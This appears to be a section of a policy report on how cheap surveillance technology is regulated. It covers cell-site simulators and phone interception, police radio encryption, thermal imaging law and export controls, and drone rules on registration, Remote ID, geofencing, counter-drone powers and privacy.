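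A fake cell tower, also called a cell-site simulator or Stingray after a well-known model, imitates a carrier's base station. Nearby phones connect to it because its signal is strong. Second-generation networks, the digital systems of the 1990s, checked each phone's identity but gave the phone no way to check theirs. A fake tower could therefore collect each phone's identifying number, locate the phone and, if suitably equipped, turn off its encryption. Its operator could then listen to a call while relaying it to the real network.

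For years, police forces bought such devices for tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and told the public very little about them. The Cato Institute's *Stingray new frontier police surveillance* describes agencies signing non-disclosure agreements, refusing requests for records and deceiving courts. By 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union had found 75 agencies that owned one, in 27 states and the District of Columbia. Since 2015, Justice Department policy has generally required federal agents to get a warrant before using one, and has forbidden them to use it to collect the content of calls.

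Amateurs could do something similar for much less. In 2010 the security researcher Chris Paget demonstrated a home-made fake tower that cost about $1,500. Later that year Karsten Nohl and Sylvain Munaut showed an audience in Berlin how to intercept and decrypt a call with a laptop and a few phones costing about $15 each. The old cipher had become weak enough to break, so they needed no fake tower. Not counting the laptop, the equipment to intercept some digital calls cost less than the $200 the House committee had estimated for analog calls eleven years earlier, though using it took considerable skill.

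Pell and Soghoian expected interception to spread to foreign governments, criminals and the tabloid press, and this has partly happened. In 2018 the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged signs of unauthorized fake towers in Washington, D.C., and police in several countries have since arrested people who used them to send fraudulent text messages. But there is no good evidence that ordinary people went back to listening to strangers' calls as they had in the early 1990s.

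Better networks are probably one reason. Since the third generation (3G), networks have had to prove their identity to the phone. Attackers can sometimes get around this by forcing a phone onto 2G, but since 2021 Android has let owners of some phones turn off 2G connections. Many conversations have also moved to apps with end-to-end encryption, so a fake tower that intercepts them gets only scrambled data.

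Pell and Soghoian are right that fixing the network did more than outlawing the scanner. They are less convincing if they mean that Congress should have dropped the device ban, since the ban may have helped keep digital scanners off the market. Congress also could not easily have required encryption in 1986, when encryption would have cost more than many of the phones. By 1992, with digital networks on the way, Congress could have required carriers to encrypt them well. Instead it left the decision to companies that were more worried about capacity and fraud, and some of their weak ciphers stayed in use for decades.

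### Police radio goes silent

Encryption can also protect the state from eavesdropping by the public. Americans have listened to police radio since at least 1933, when Bayonne, New Jersey, installed a two-way system. In 1982 police officers in Parsons, Kansas, guessed that 10 to 40 percent of the town's homes had a scanner, according to the Kansas Press Association's *The distance between the police and public is literally widening* (2026). Newsrooms kept a scanner running all day and sent reporters out when something serious happened.

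ECPA left people free to listen to police radio as long as it was unencrypted. Police protected sensitive conversations by using codes, asking officers to telephone the station, and keeping encrypted channels for operations such as raids. A few states restricted listeners instead. New York, for example, made it an offence for anyone without a permit to fit a car with a radio that could receive police frequencies.

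Since about 2020, many departments have encrypted all their radio traffic, including routine dispatch. The Kansas column calls the move "all but complete" across the country, but it gives no national count, so the claim may be too strong. In Colorado, where reporters have followed the matter closely, at least 30 agencies had encrypted dispatch channels in about 2022, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *A year after the legislature passed a law on police radio encryption*. The state has more than 200 law enforcement agencies, but the 30 included Denver's police, so the share of residents affected was much larger than the share of agencies. Police in Wichita, the largest city in Kansas, followed in April 2026.

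Police give two main reasons for encrypting their radio. The first is officer safety, since a suspect who can hear the dispatcher knows when officers are coming and from where. This argument has grown stronger as listening has become cheaper. One officer in Parsons said in 1982 that he had never found a criminal with a scanner, but anyone with a phone can now listen to an open police channel through a free app. But the evidence that criminals often do so is mostly anecdotal, and departments rarely publish figures.

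The second reason is to protect personal data. Dispatchers read out names, dates of birth, addresses and criminal records of people who may be victims, witnesses or children. *Going Dark* (Curl, 2026) reports that police officials regard encryption as essential for this information. The FBI has given agencies until 1 October 2027 to protect data from its criminal justice databases when they transmit it. Sedgwick County, which includes Wichita, cited this rule when it announced the change.

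Privacy is a good reason to encrypt some police radio traffic, but not every channel. A woman reporting an assault has not agreed to share the details with anyone who owns a scanner. But the FBI rule does not cover all dispatch traffic, and an agency can send personal details over a separate encrypted channel or to the computer in a patrol car. Palo Alto, California, encrypted its police radio in January 2021, then reopened it in September 2022 and told officers to keep personal information off the air where they could.

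Reporters object that encryption leaves them dependent on the police they are supposed to be watching. A press officer can decide which incidents to announce, when, and how to describe them. Residents also lose an early warning of a shooting or police chase nearby, unless the department posts one. Fire and ambulance channels often stay open, as they have in Sedgwick County, but they reveal little about how the police behave.

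One compromise is to delay the feed. In 2022 Chicago began encrypting its police channels and putting the recordings online 30 minutes later. By then a burglar can learn little from them about where officers are, but a reporter can still check the official account of an arrest against what officers said at the time. The delay makes breaking news much harder to cover, because reporters may arrive after everyone has left. Personal data in the recordings also becomes public unless someone removes it first.

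Other departments give or sell newsrooms radios that can decrypt the signal. Police in Pueblo, Colorado, let local news organizations buy them, and Colorado Springs reached its own agreements. This gets reporters to the scene in time, but they need police permission to listen. The department decides who counts as a journalist and can threaten to take the radio back. Freelancers, small websites and neighbours with scanners may get no access.

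A bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly (2020) would have required agencies to consider a public feed, possibly delayed. The law that legislators passed the following year, the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Public broadcast of governmental radio communications*, instead requires an agency that encrypts all its radio traffic to work with Colorado news organizations on a policy that gives them access to its main dispatch channels. The agency may check their credentials, charge for the equipment and impose "reasonable restrictions" on its use.

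The legislators did not define a reasonable restriction. While the bill was pending, the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Amendments to police bills address public access to internal affairs records* reported that Denver's police had insisted on indemnity clauses, which would make newsrooms cover certain legal costs, and that the newsrooms had refused. A year after the law passed, journalists in Denver and Aurora still could not listen to police radio. The police had no reason to hurry, since their radios stayed encrypted while the two sides disagreed.

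## Thermal imaging, police warrants and export controls

A thermal camera turns the infrared radiation from a warm house into a picture. The owner can't encrypt this radiation the way phone companies could encrypt the radio signals that scanners picked up. In the early 1990s few people outside armies, industry and the police had a thermal camera, but today anyone can buy one that plugs into a phone. The U.S. Supreme Court responded by requiring police to get a warrant before they point a thermal camera at a home, and governments restricted exports of the better models, but private buyers face almost no rules.

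### What a thermal camera measures

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises steeply with temperature:

power per unit area = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant, and ε describes how readily the material radiates. Skin at 33 °C (306 K) gives off (306 ÷ 293)⁴ = 1.19 times as much radiation as a wall at 20 °C (293 K) with the same ε, which is enough to make a person stand out in a thermal image in complete darkness.

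Cheap thermal cameras detect infrared radiation with a grid of tiny elements that warm slightly when it hits them. These cameras are smaller and cheaper than models with cooled sensors, but less sensitive, according to *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012), a study by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses.

Thermal cameras are good at finding people outdoors. In April 2013, a camera on a police helicopter showed a Boston Marathon bombing suspect lying under the plastic cover of a boat. Thermal cameras can also show what someone has just touched. In 2022, researchers at the University of Glasgow used the heat that fingers leave on a keyboard to work out passwords typed up to a minute earlier.

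Thermal cameras reveal little about the inside of a house because they measure only the temperature of its outer surface. A very hot room may warm the wall or roof enough to show up, and builders use the same effect to find missing insulation. But a person behind a brick wall is invisible to the camera, and even ordinary window glass blocks the wavelengths it detects. Systems that sense people through walls use radio waves instead.

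The handheld thermal imagers that police used in the 1990s generally cost more than $10,000. In 2014 FLIR, the leading American maker, released an iPhone case with a thermal camera for $349, and its rival Seek Thermal sold a plug-in camera for $199. The price of a basic thermal camera had fallen about 50-fold, though FLIR's had only 4,800 pixels (80 × 60). By 2025, a Chinese phone attachment with ten times as many pixels cost $200 to $300.

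Cameras with a longer range cost more. The U.S. Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid Cameras*, a guide to export-controlled equipment, lists a $1,499 handheld viewer that can show an animal more than a kilometre away, and an $8,495 camera for boats. GII's *Asia-Pacific Thermal Imaging Systems Market* estimates that detector prices are falling by 15 to 20 percent a year, a rate that would halve them every three to four years.

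### Kyllo v. United States

At 3:20 a.m. on 16 January 1992, federal agent William Elliott and a helper used a thermal imager to scan Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, from a vehicle in the street. Elliott suspected that Kyllo was growing marijuana, which usually needs powerful lamps when grown indoors. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the home, and that the home was warmer than those next door. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants. Kyllo pleaded guilty but kept the right to challenge the scan on appeal.

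In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the thermal scan of Kyllo's home was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for an unusual majority of two conservatives and three more liberal justices. Under their rule, police conduct a search when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise learn only by going inside. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant to search Kyllo's home was valid without the evidence from the scan.

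The government argued that the imager had picked up only heat leaving the outside of the house. Scalia replied that the microphone in *Katz* had picked up only sound reaching the outside of the telephone booth, and the Court had still called that a search. The government also argued that the scan had revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that every detail of a home is intimate. He wrote that even this crude imager might reveal when "the lady of the house" took her nightly sauna, and that an officer could not know in advance what a scan would show.

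Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought that heat enters the public domain once it leaves a building. A passer-by might notice, for example, that snow melts faster on one roof than on another. In his view, inferring what was happening inside from such public facts, as the agents had done, could not be a search. He thought the rare homeowner who wanted to keep unusual heat private could insulate the house, and that legislators should deal with any future devices that could actually see through walls.

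Stevens was right about how little this scan revealed. An expert report for Kyllo showed that, at the camera's default settings, only the outline of the house was visible. The walls looked hot after someone turned up the gain and contrast. Scalia was more concerned with later devices, and warned of imaging that "could discern all human activity in the home". Thermal cameras have improved greatly since then but still can't do that. His rule is still practical, because police can follow it without first working out how much each new model reveals.

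### When a device becomes common

Stevens also criticised the words "not in general public use". He thought a device threatened privacy more as it spread, so he found it "somewhat perverse" to withdraw protection once the device was common. He doubted that thermal imagers were rare even then. Manufacturers had made 10,000 to 12,000 of the model used on Kyllo's home, its predecessor and a competing product, and anyone could rent one by telephone. Scalia replied that the Court had already relied on how common a technology was when it allowed police to look into a garden from a plane in *Ciraolo*. He thought thermal imaging was clearly not yet routine, so he declined to reconsider the point.

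Hardware shops now sell thermal cameras, so thermal imaging is much closer to routine. No federal appeals court appears to have ruled that this lets police scan homes without a warrant, but prosecutors could use the wording of *Kyllo* to argue that it does. Judges who want to keep the warrant requirement have two good answers. Scalia first stated the rule as applying "at least where" a device was not in general use, which leaves open whether it still applies once the device is common. And although many people own thermal cameras, few regularly use them to scan other people's houses.

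A federal appeals court applied the phrase to electricity meters in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, Illinois, had used an $11 million federal grant to install smart meters, which recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The city kept up to three years of readings, or about 105,000 per home, compared with 36 from a meter read monthly. Appliances draw power in recognisable patterns, so the readings could suggest when people slept, cooked or went out. Residents could not refuse the meters if they wanted electricity.

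Judge Michael Kanne wrote for the court that collecting the readings was a search. The readings revealed at least as much as the scan in *Kyllo*, and an analyst could use them to look for the same grow lamps. He interpreted "general public use" as requiring a technology to be both widely available and routinely used by the public, and decided that smart meters did not yet qualify. In *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* (2018), the law professor Orin Kerr noted that collecting the readings counts as a search at least until smart meters are in general public use.

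The residents lost anyway, because the court considered the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the data to run the grid, and the city had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order. Kanne warned that this conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or gave police easier access.

Techdirt's *City-Owned Utility Pulling Electric Use Info Every 15 Minutes Is A Search* objected that residents would have less protection as the government installed more meters. By 2022, more than 70 percent of American electricity meters were smart meters. This might not matter under a strict reading of Kanne's test, since the public doesn't use the meters to observe anyone. But if installation alone counted, a city could weaken its residents' rights by installing enough meters.

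Companies could have the same effect by selling devices to the public. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* argues that when judges wait for customs around a new technology to settle, they let its makers shape those customs while police use it unchecked. The Court partly avoided this problem in *Kyllo* by ruling early. It could have avoided the rest by omitting the phrase about public use, which was not needed to decide the case. In *McKelvey*, the Alaska Supreme Court later rejected the public-use test under its state constitution.

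The warrant rule has lasted 25 years. Police now have less reason to test it, because many states have legalised marijuana and efficient LED lamps give off less heat. Oregon has let adults grow a few plants at home since 2015.

### Why many cameras run at nine frames a second

Governments restrict exports of thermal cameras because soldiers use them to find and aim at people in the dark. The United States and about 40 other countries coordinate their rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and goods with military uses. China is not a member. A rule that the Federal Register (2009) published in May 2009 set American requirements by the number of elements in the sensor and by frame rate, the number of pictures per second. For complete uncooled cameras going to civilian buyers, the main requirements were:

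| Camera | Where exporters needed a licence |
|---|---|
| Up to 9 frames a second | Almost nowhere except embargoed countries |
| More than 9 and up to 60 frames, with up to 111,000 elements | Most countries other than Canada and 36 mostly allied countries |
| More than 60 frames, or more than 9 frames with over 111,000 elements | Generally everywhere except Canada |

The limit of 111,000 elements just allows a 384 × 288 sensor, which has 110,592. At nine frames a second, a car going 60 km/h moves almost two metres between frames, compared with 28 centimetres at 60 frames a second. The slower rate makes it much harder to aim a gun at a moving target, but has little effect on a plumber looking for a leak.

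Many manufacturers therefore sell the same model in a fast and a slow version, as the U.S. Department of Energy notes. A consumer product that runs at nine frames per second or fewer can be exported to most of the world without a licence. The 2009 rule also required a licence to export software that could speed up a slow camera. Americans can still buy the fast version within the United States.

The United States has since loosened its controls. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the licence requirement for many cameras going to military users in allied countries, partly because such cameras were available worldwide. In 2009 exporters had to report every camera they sold under the relaxed rules, but by August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Thermal imaging camera reporting*, they had to report only unlicensed exports of more than 100 thermal monoculars or binoculars to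 certain allied countries.

The latest change, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), took effect on 13 August. The bureau removed the licence requirement for exporting most drones that fly for less than three hours, but kept stricter controls on those carrying certain thermal cameras. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* quotes the reason, which is that an adversary could otherwise buy "inexpensive, low-endurance drones" and remove the sensors. The same day, President Donald Trump imposed tariffs on some imported drones and parts, as Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) reports. The tariffs make foreign equipment more expensive for Americans, but they were meant to help American manufacturers, not to protect privacy.

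### Whether the controls slowed the spread

Export controls work best when a few factories in cooperating countries make nearly everything. This was already becoming less true of thermal cameras in 2012, when the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 45 American makers and sellers of night-vision equipment. They named 106 foreign competitors, 24 of them outside the Wassenaar export-control group. But 14 of those 24 were in Israel, Singapore or Taiwan, which said they followed the same controls. Eight of the other ten were Chinese.

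American sales of uncooled cameras for civilian or mixed use jumped in 2010, just after the export rules loosened. The looser rules may have contributed, but the recovery from the recession probably explains part of the increase, because domestic sales, which had never needed an export licence, also jumped.

Chinese manufacturers then grew quickly. By 2023 they made half of all thermal imagers shipped worldwide, according to figures from the research firm Yole in *China takes half the thermal imager market*. PR Newswire's *Top 5 Thermal Camera Manufacturers in 2025 Take 88% Market Share* (2025), a promotional release, reports that one Chinese company, Raytron, produced a 1920 × 1080 sensor in 2021, which has about 2.1 million elements, 19 times the American threshold. The same release reports that five companies hold 88 percent of the market. Two of the five are Chinese, so no single government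 has the authority over all five that would make such a concentrated industry easy to control.

The controls may have delayed foreign armies' access to the best sensors, and Western companies still lead in military equipment. But they probably didn't slow the spread of cheap cameras much after about 2012. Several Chinese phone attachments now run at 25 frames a second, well above the nine-frame limit. The controls may also have helped Chinese companies by making American cameras harder to buy, though China had its own military reasons to build the industry. They did very little for householders' privacy, because nine frames a second is enough to scan a stationary object such as a house.

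### Why private users faced few rules

The phone attachments caused far less alarm than the Kodak did. Their pictures are usually too coarse to identify a stranger, so newspapers have little use for them. Walls and windows keep the cameras from seeing people indoors. Anyone worried about the heat that does escape can add insulation, which Simmons mentions as a countermeasure and which also cuts the heating bill.

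Thermal cameras also have many harmless uses. Firefighters use them to find people in smoke, electricians to find overheating wires, and rescue teams to search for lost walkers. TechInsights' *Chinese Automakers Adopt Raytron, Will Night Vision See Demand Growth?* (2026) describes cars that use the sensors to spot obstacles up to 300 metres away in the dark. A ban would have deprived these users of a valuable tool while preventing very little harm to householders. Voyeurism and harassment laws can cover some of the worst abuses without mentioning thermal cameras.

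Hunting is the main exception. Many hunters believe in "fair chase", the idea that an animal should have a reasonable chance of escape. A thermal camera reduces that chance by revealing a deer that its colouring would otherwise hide. The Boone and Crockett Club, which keeps records of North American trophies, does not accept animals taken using thermal imaging. Some states have made this norm law. In January 2022 Utah's wildlife board banned people from using thermal or night-vision devices to locate big game from 48 hours before a hunt until 48 hours after it.

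Governments relax such limits for animals they want culled. Texas lets hunters use thermal sights at night against feral hogs, which damage crops. Germany changed its weapons law in 2020 so that licensed hunters could fit night-vision and thermal attachments to their scopes, and many German states allow them against wild boar, partly to contain African swine fever. Restrictions are easier to impose on hunters than on other camera owners because most hunters already need a licence, which they can lose. But a warden still has to catch a hunter using the device, often at night and on private land.

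## Drones and government control of the airspace

Most Americans who fly a camera drone must register, pass a test and have the drone broadcast its position. Private owners of thermal cameras, which became cheap at about the same time, face almost no rules. Governments already controlled the airspace, and a drone can hit an airliner or carry explosives. These facts explain the difference far better than concern about privacy does.

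### A camera without a photographer

The Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, its first ready-to-fly drone, in 2013 for $679, and buyers had to add their own camera. By 2024 DJI was selling the Neo, a 135-gram drone with a built-in camera, for $199. Before drones, looking down on a garden required a tall building or a hired aircraft. A drone owner can send a camera over a fence, round the back of a house or up to a tenth-floor window.

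Most cheap drones have a wide-angle lens, so they must fly close to capture much detail. With a 24 mm lens and a sensor 6,000 pixels wide, a face is about 10 pixels high from 100 metres away and 96 pixels high from ten metres. The propellers are hard to ignore at ten metres, so a person filmed by a drone usually notices it, unlike someone photographed with a telephoto lens, who may never know. But the person can't tell who is flying the drone.

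A drone's pilot is probably nearby. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* summarises a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. In 58 percent of the study's position records, the drone was within about 185 metres of its operator. But a hedge or a row of houses can hide a pilot at that distance, and people who cannot find the pilot cannot show them the disapproval that restrains street photographers.

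### Registration and pilot tests

In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners to register drones that weigh between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms). Registration costs $5 for three years, and the owner must mark the registration number on the aircraft. A federal court struck down the rule for hobbyists in May 2017 because Congress had barred the agency from regulating model aircraft. Congress restored the rule that December.

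The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 registered drones in November 2025, slightly fewer than the 854,694 that DroneXL (2022) reported for March 2022. Neither figure is an exact count of drones, because the FAA adds together commercial registrations, which are per aircraft, and recreational registrations, which are per person and may cover several drones.

In its 2026 forecast, the FAA estimates that hobbyists were flying about 1.59 million drones of the regulated weight in 2025. This looks too high, because the estimate covers about 323,000 registered owners, and the agency's survey found that they flew an average of three such drones each, or just under a million in total. The FAA also estimates that Americans had 885,000 drones below that weight, most of them probably toys. Owners don't have to register these if they fly them only for fun.

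Commercial drone pilots must pass a written exam, and more than nine in ten candidates do. Hobbyists take a free online test that lets them correct their mistakes. Both groups must normally keep the drone in sight, and commercial pilots must generally stay below 400 feet. The tests cover where people may fly but include very little on the rules for filming others.

### What Remote ID reveals

People on the ground can't read the registration number on a drone overhead, so the FAA introduced Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate, which it began to enforce fully in March 2024. The drone must broadcast an identifying number, its position, height and speed, and the position of the pilot's controller by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Owners can fit an older drone with a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the controller's position. Drones without Remote ID may fly only at approved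 sites, unless they are light enough to be exempt.

Anyone within range can use a phone app to read a drone's broadcast, which includes the pilot's location and an identification number. Only the FAA can match that number to a name, which it shares with police.

Some pilots thought that broadcasting their location exposed them to angry strangers. Tyler Brennan, who owned a drone-racing shop, argued in court that the constant broadcasting amounted to a search without a warrant. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 2022, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy about their location while flying. The court left room for a later challenge if police misused the data.

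It is unclear how many pilots comply. The FAA study counted Remote ID signals, so it missed drones that sent none. This may partly explain why DJI made over 96 percent of the drones detected, since DJI builds the transmitter in and hobbyists who assemble their own drones may leave it out. A reliable compliance rate would require radar or cameras to find drones that send no signal, and nobody seems to have published one for the whole country.

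The study does suggest that many pilots who broadcast ignore other rules. Near airports, the FAA publishes maps showing the maximum height at which it will automatically approve drone flights. Unmanned Airspace reports that 58 percent of operations were above the mapped limits. That figure must refer only to flights in mapped areas, since just 39 percent of all operations took place there. Some of these pilots may have had special permission, but it is unlikely that most did.

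Police have also been slow to use Remote ID. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that many state and local forces knew little about it. An officer who takes a neighbour's call about a drone may not know that a phone can show the pilot's position.

### DJI takes down its fence

The FAA bans or restricts drones around airports, over much of the Washington area, near major sports events and close to wildfires. Legal restrictions don't physically stop a drone, but for about a decade DJI's software prevented its drones from taking off or flying in many sensitive places, a practice called geofencing. After a government employee accidentally crashed a DJI Phantom on the White House lawn in January 2015, DJI announced within days that an update would keep its drones out of central Washington.

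Geofencing built flight restrictions into the drone itself, so it worked even on people who had never read the rules. It also annoyed some firefighters and surveyors, who had permission to fly near an airport but first had to get DJI to unlock the drone.

In January 2025 DJI removed its mandatory geofence in the United States, as it had in much of Europe a year earlier. Its software now shows a warning that pilots can dismiss. The company said responsibility belonged with the operator, that the FAA had never required geofencing, and that Remote ID gave the authorities another way to enforce the law. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, replied that there was good evidence geofencing had made flying safer.

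Geofencing had never kept every drone out of restricted airspace. Four days before DJI announced it was removing the feature, a man flew one of the company's drones into restricted airspace over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and hit a firefighting plane, leaving a hole in its wing. Even so, removing geofencing was probably a mistake on safety grounds. DJI made nearly all the drones, so its default setting had restrained more careless pilots than any number of inspectors could. The FAA could have made geofencing compulsory while it was already standard, but it didn't, so DJI was free to drop it.

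### Cutting off foreign drones

The US government instead used its power to approve products to keep new DJI models out. Most devices that use radio need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. In the defence act for 2025, Congress told the commission to stop approving DJI's equipment unless a security agency cleared the company within a year. No agency did, and on 22 December 2025 the FCC went further by barring approval of all new foreign-made drone models and of the main parts designed for them.

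An FCC fact sheet (2025) justified the decision partly by citing the large events the country was about to host, including the 2026 World Cup. A later one (FCC, 2026) cited fears of attacks, unauthorised surveillance and data theft, and said that reliance on foreign drones was harming American manufacturers. Shops could keep selling already approved models, and owners could keep flying them. But *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List* (Inman, Roberson and colleagues, 2025) points out that even minor changes to equipment often need a new approval. Older models may therefore be hard to keep in production.

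The FCC soon made exceptions for drones that the Pentagon had vetted and for products with enough American content. In July 2026 it extended them to January 2028. At the same time it proposed a stricter rule for other drones, asking whether to end the import and sale of "military-grade" foreign models that it had already approved (FCC, 2026).

The proposed definition is very broad. According to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*, a thermal camera or a laser sensor for avoiding obstacles would be enough for a drone to qualify, so the definition would cover the DJI Mini 5 Pro, a small consumer drone. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports near-unanimous opposition, but most people who comment on such proposals own or sell drones, so the figure is a poor guide to wider opinion. The rule was still only a proposal at the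 start of December, according to Timm (2026), *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*.

Drone imports had already collapsed when the FCC acted in the last days of 2025. By the FAA's figures, they fell from about 470,000 in 2024 to about 56,000 in 2025. Tariffs probably contributed, as did customs officers, who had been holding up DJI shipments since 2024 on suspicion of forced labour, which the company denied. Demand was also weakening after a boom during the pandemic. Drones last about three years on average, so a continued shortage would eventually reduce the number in use.

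These measures were meant to address security agencies' concerns about surveillance by foreign governments, not to protect people from their neighbours. An American drone can look through a bedroom window just as well as a Chinese one. If drones become scarcer and more expensive, bystanders may still benefit, but search teams and farmers will lose cheap equipment.

### Who may bring a drone down

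Until recently, an American police chief who saw a dangerous drone over a stadium could do little except look for the pilot. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying one is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Jamming its radio link is also illegal. Taking control of the link might violate the 1968 wiretap law, because it can involve intercepting the signals between drone and pilot. Congress had exempted only a few federal departments.

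The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence act for 2026, extended the exemption to state and local police and prison authorities in December 2025. They may track, seize, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat if their officers have had federally approved training and their equipment is on an approved list. The act gave private people no such power, so only government authorities may intervene.

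The World Cup, held in the United States, Canada and Mexico from 11 June to 19 July 2026, was the first large test. The federal government had given $250 million to the American host states and the Washington area for counter-drone work, and the Army and FBI expanded their training, as UAS Magazine's *U.S. Army, FBI expand counter-drone training ahead of 2026 World Cup* reports. But the FCC did not issue the waivers that let suppliers sell the equipment and local police operate it until the beginning of July, when the tournament was more than half over, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026).

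Training was still scarce in October, when 29 governors asked for more places at the FBI's counter-drone school. They also asked for a course for prison staff, whose main problem is drones that deliver drugs and phones (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*).

Drones pose a real threat, though officials do not always give the public much evidence of it. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested five men accused of planning to use drones with explosives near a fight night at the White House in June, but that the government did not name them in its announcement. Careless flying is easier to document. *FBI Task Force Grounds Drones Disrupting Wash. Wildfire Response* (2026) reports that an FBI team detected 41 unauthorised drones near wildfires around Spokane, Washington, in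 August.

Even suspected drones have closed European airports. In December 2018, reported sightings stopped flights at London's Gatwick for more than a day and disrupted journeys for about 140,000 passengers. Police never found a culprit, and no clear photograph of a drone there emerged. Reported sightings also closed Copenhagen airport for nearly four hours in September 2025 and Munich airport on two successive nights in early October. Within a week of the Munich closures, the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down.

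Airports can't safely ignore reports of drones, but witnesses at night are often wrong. In late 2024, residents of New Jersey and nearby states reported swarms of mysterious drones. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads. According to Newsweek, federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars. Remote ID should help officials rule out drones that broadcast their identity, but it can't show whether a light that sends no signal is a hostile drone or a planet.

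### Privacy as somebody else's job

The FAA has mostly declined to regulate privacy. When it wrote its rules for commercial drones in 2016, it said privacy was outside their scope. The privacy group EPIC sued over the omission and lost in 2018, because the judges thought it had not shown that the rules harmed its members. The federal government organised talks between companies and campaigners, who agreed in 2016 on guidelines against hovering over private property or recording people without good reason, but the guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty.

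A drone rule designed for safety can fail to protect bystanders' privacy. The task force that proposed the 250-gram registration limit in 2015 based it on the chance that a falling drone would kill someone. Manufacturers responded with drones weighing 249 grams, and DJI has sold several with excellent cameras. A hobbyist can fly one over a neighbour's pool without registering it or broadcasting Remote ID. A model plane over the limit must be registered even if it has no camera, and it must broadcast Remote ID outside approved sites.

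The European Union requires the operator of even a light drone to register if the drone has a sensor that can capture personal data, unless it is a toy. Britain adopted a similar rule in January 2026 for camera drones of 100 grams or more. Registration does not stop anyone from filming, but both rules make the camera a reason for control.

In the United States, the states have made most of the rules on drones and privacy. Some amended existing laws, as California did with section 1708.8 of its Civil Code. Since 2015, a new law in Florida has forbidden people to use a drone to record someone on private property, with the intention of watching them, where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. The law presumes that they have one if nobody standing lawfully at ground level could see them, even if they are visible from the air. A tall fence can therefore give someone legal protection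 from drones in Florida, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ciraolo* that police could look into a fenced yard from a plane without a warrant.

Texas went furthest, with a 2013 law that made it a crime to use a drone to photograph private property, or a person on it, with intent to conduct surveillance. The law did not define "surveillance", and its long list of exceptions covered estate agents, professors and oil pipeline companies but not reporters. A separate part of the law banned low flights over prisons, stadiums and industrial sites.

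The National Press Photographers Association, a Texas newspaper group and a reporter sued, and a trial judge struck down both parts of the Texas drone law in 2022. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023). It accepted that the First Amendment gives some protection to photographing news from a drone, but held that Texas had a substantial interest in privacy and had tailored the law closely enough to it. The judges reasoned that drones can take pictures that a person on the ground could not. They thought the rules on low flights regulated flying and had nothing to do with speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

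The court was right to distinguish views from the air from views from the street, and its ruling shows that American legislators can restrict drone pictures more tightly. The Texas list of exceptions is harder to defend. If a photograph of a back garden invades privacy, it does so whether an estate agent or a journalist took it.

### A shotgun in Kentucky

Some people acted against drones without waiting for new laws. In July 2015 William Merideth of Hillview, Kentucky, shot down a drone that David Boggs was flying over Merideth's garden. Merideth said it had been hovering low and his daughters were outside. Boggs said he was flying it over to photograph a friend's house and produced flight data showing a height of about 200 feet. Police charged Merideth with criminal mischief and wanton endangerment, but a local judge dismissed the case, saying Merideth had a right to shoot.

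Boggs then asked a federal court to declare that he had been flying in public airspace, and to award him $1,500 for the drone. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1946, in a case about military planes that frightened a farmer's chickens to death, that landowners own as much of the air above their land as they can use, but it did not say how high that goes. The FAA regulates flights down to the ground, but permission to fly somewhere does not necessarily protect a drone operator from a trespass claim.

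The federal judge dismissed *Boggs v. Merideth* in March 2017 without deciding the question, because a claim for damage to a drone belonged in a state court. Kentucky homeowners would be unwise to rely on the local judge's view, since shooting at an aircraft remains a federal crime and stray pellets could hit someone. Neither case established how low a drone may fly over a private garden.

### Police drones and private drones

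Local governments have used drones to inspect people's land. Long Lake Township in Michigan suspected Todd and Heather Maxon of storing scrap cars on their five acres, in violation of its zoning rules and a legal settlement. Nobody could see the cars from the road. The township hired a drone operator to photograph the property without a warrant in 2017 and 2018, and sued the couple.

Long Lake Township in Michigan used a drone to photograph a homeowner's property in a zoning dispute. A state appeals court first ruled that the flights were an unlawful search. It distinguished drones from the planes in earlier cases because drones are cheap and can easily fly close to a house. But in *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* (2024), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the township could use the photographs anyway. Courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to discourage police misconduct, and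 the judges thought this reason was too weak in a zoning dispute, so they did not decide whether the flights were a search. Michigan officials have little reason to get a warrant before they fly a drone over a garden in such a dispute, though a homeowner might still be able to sue them.

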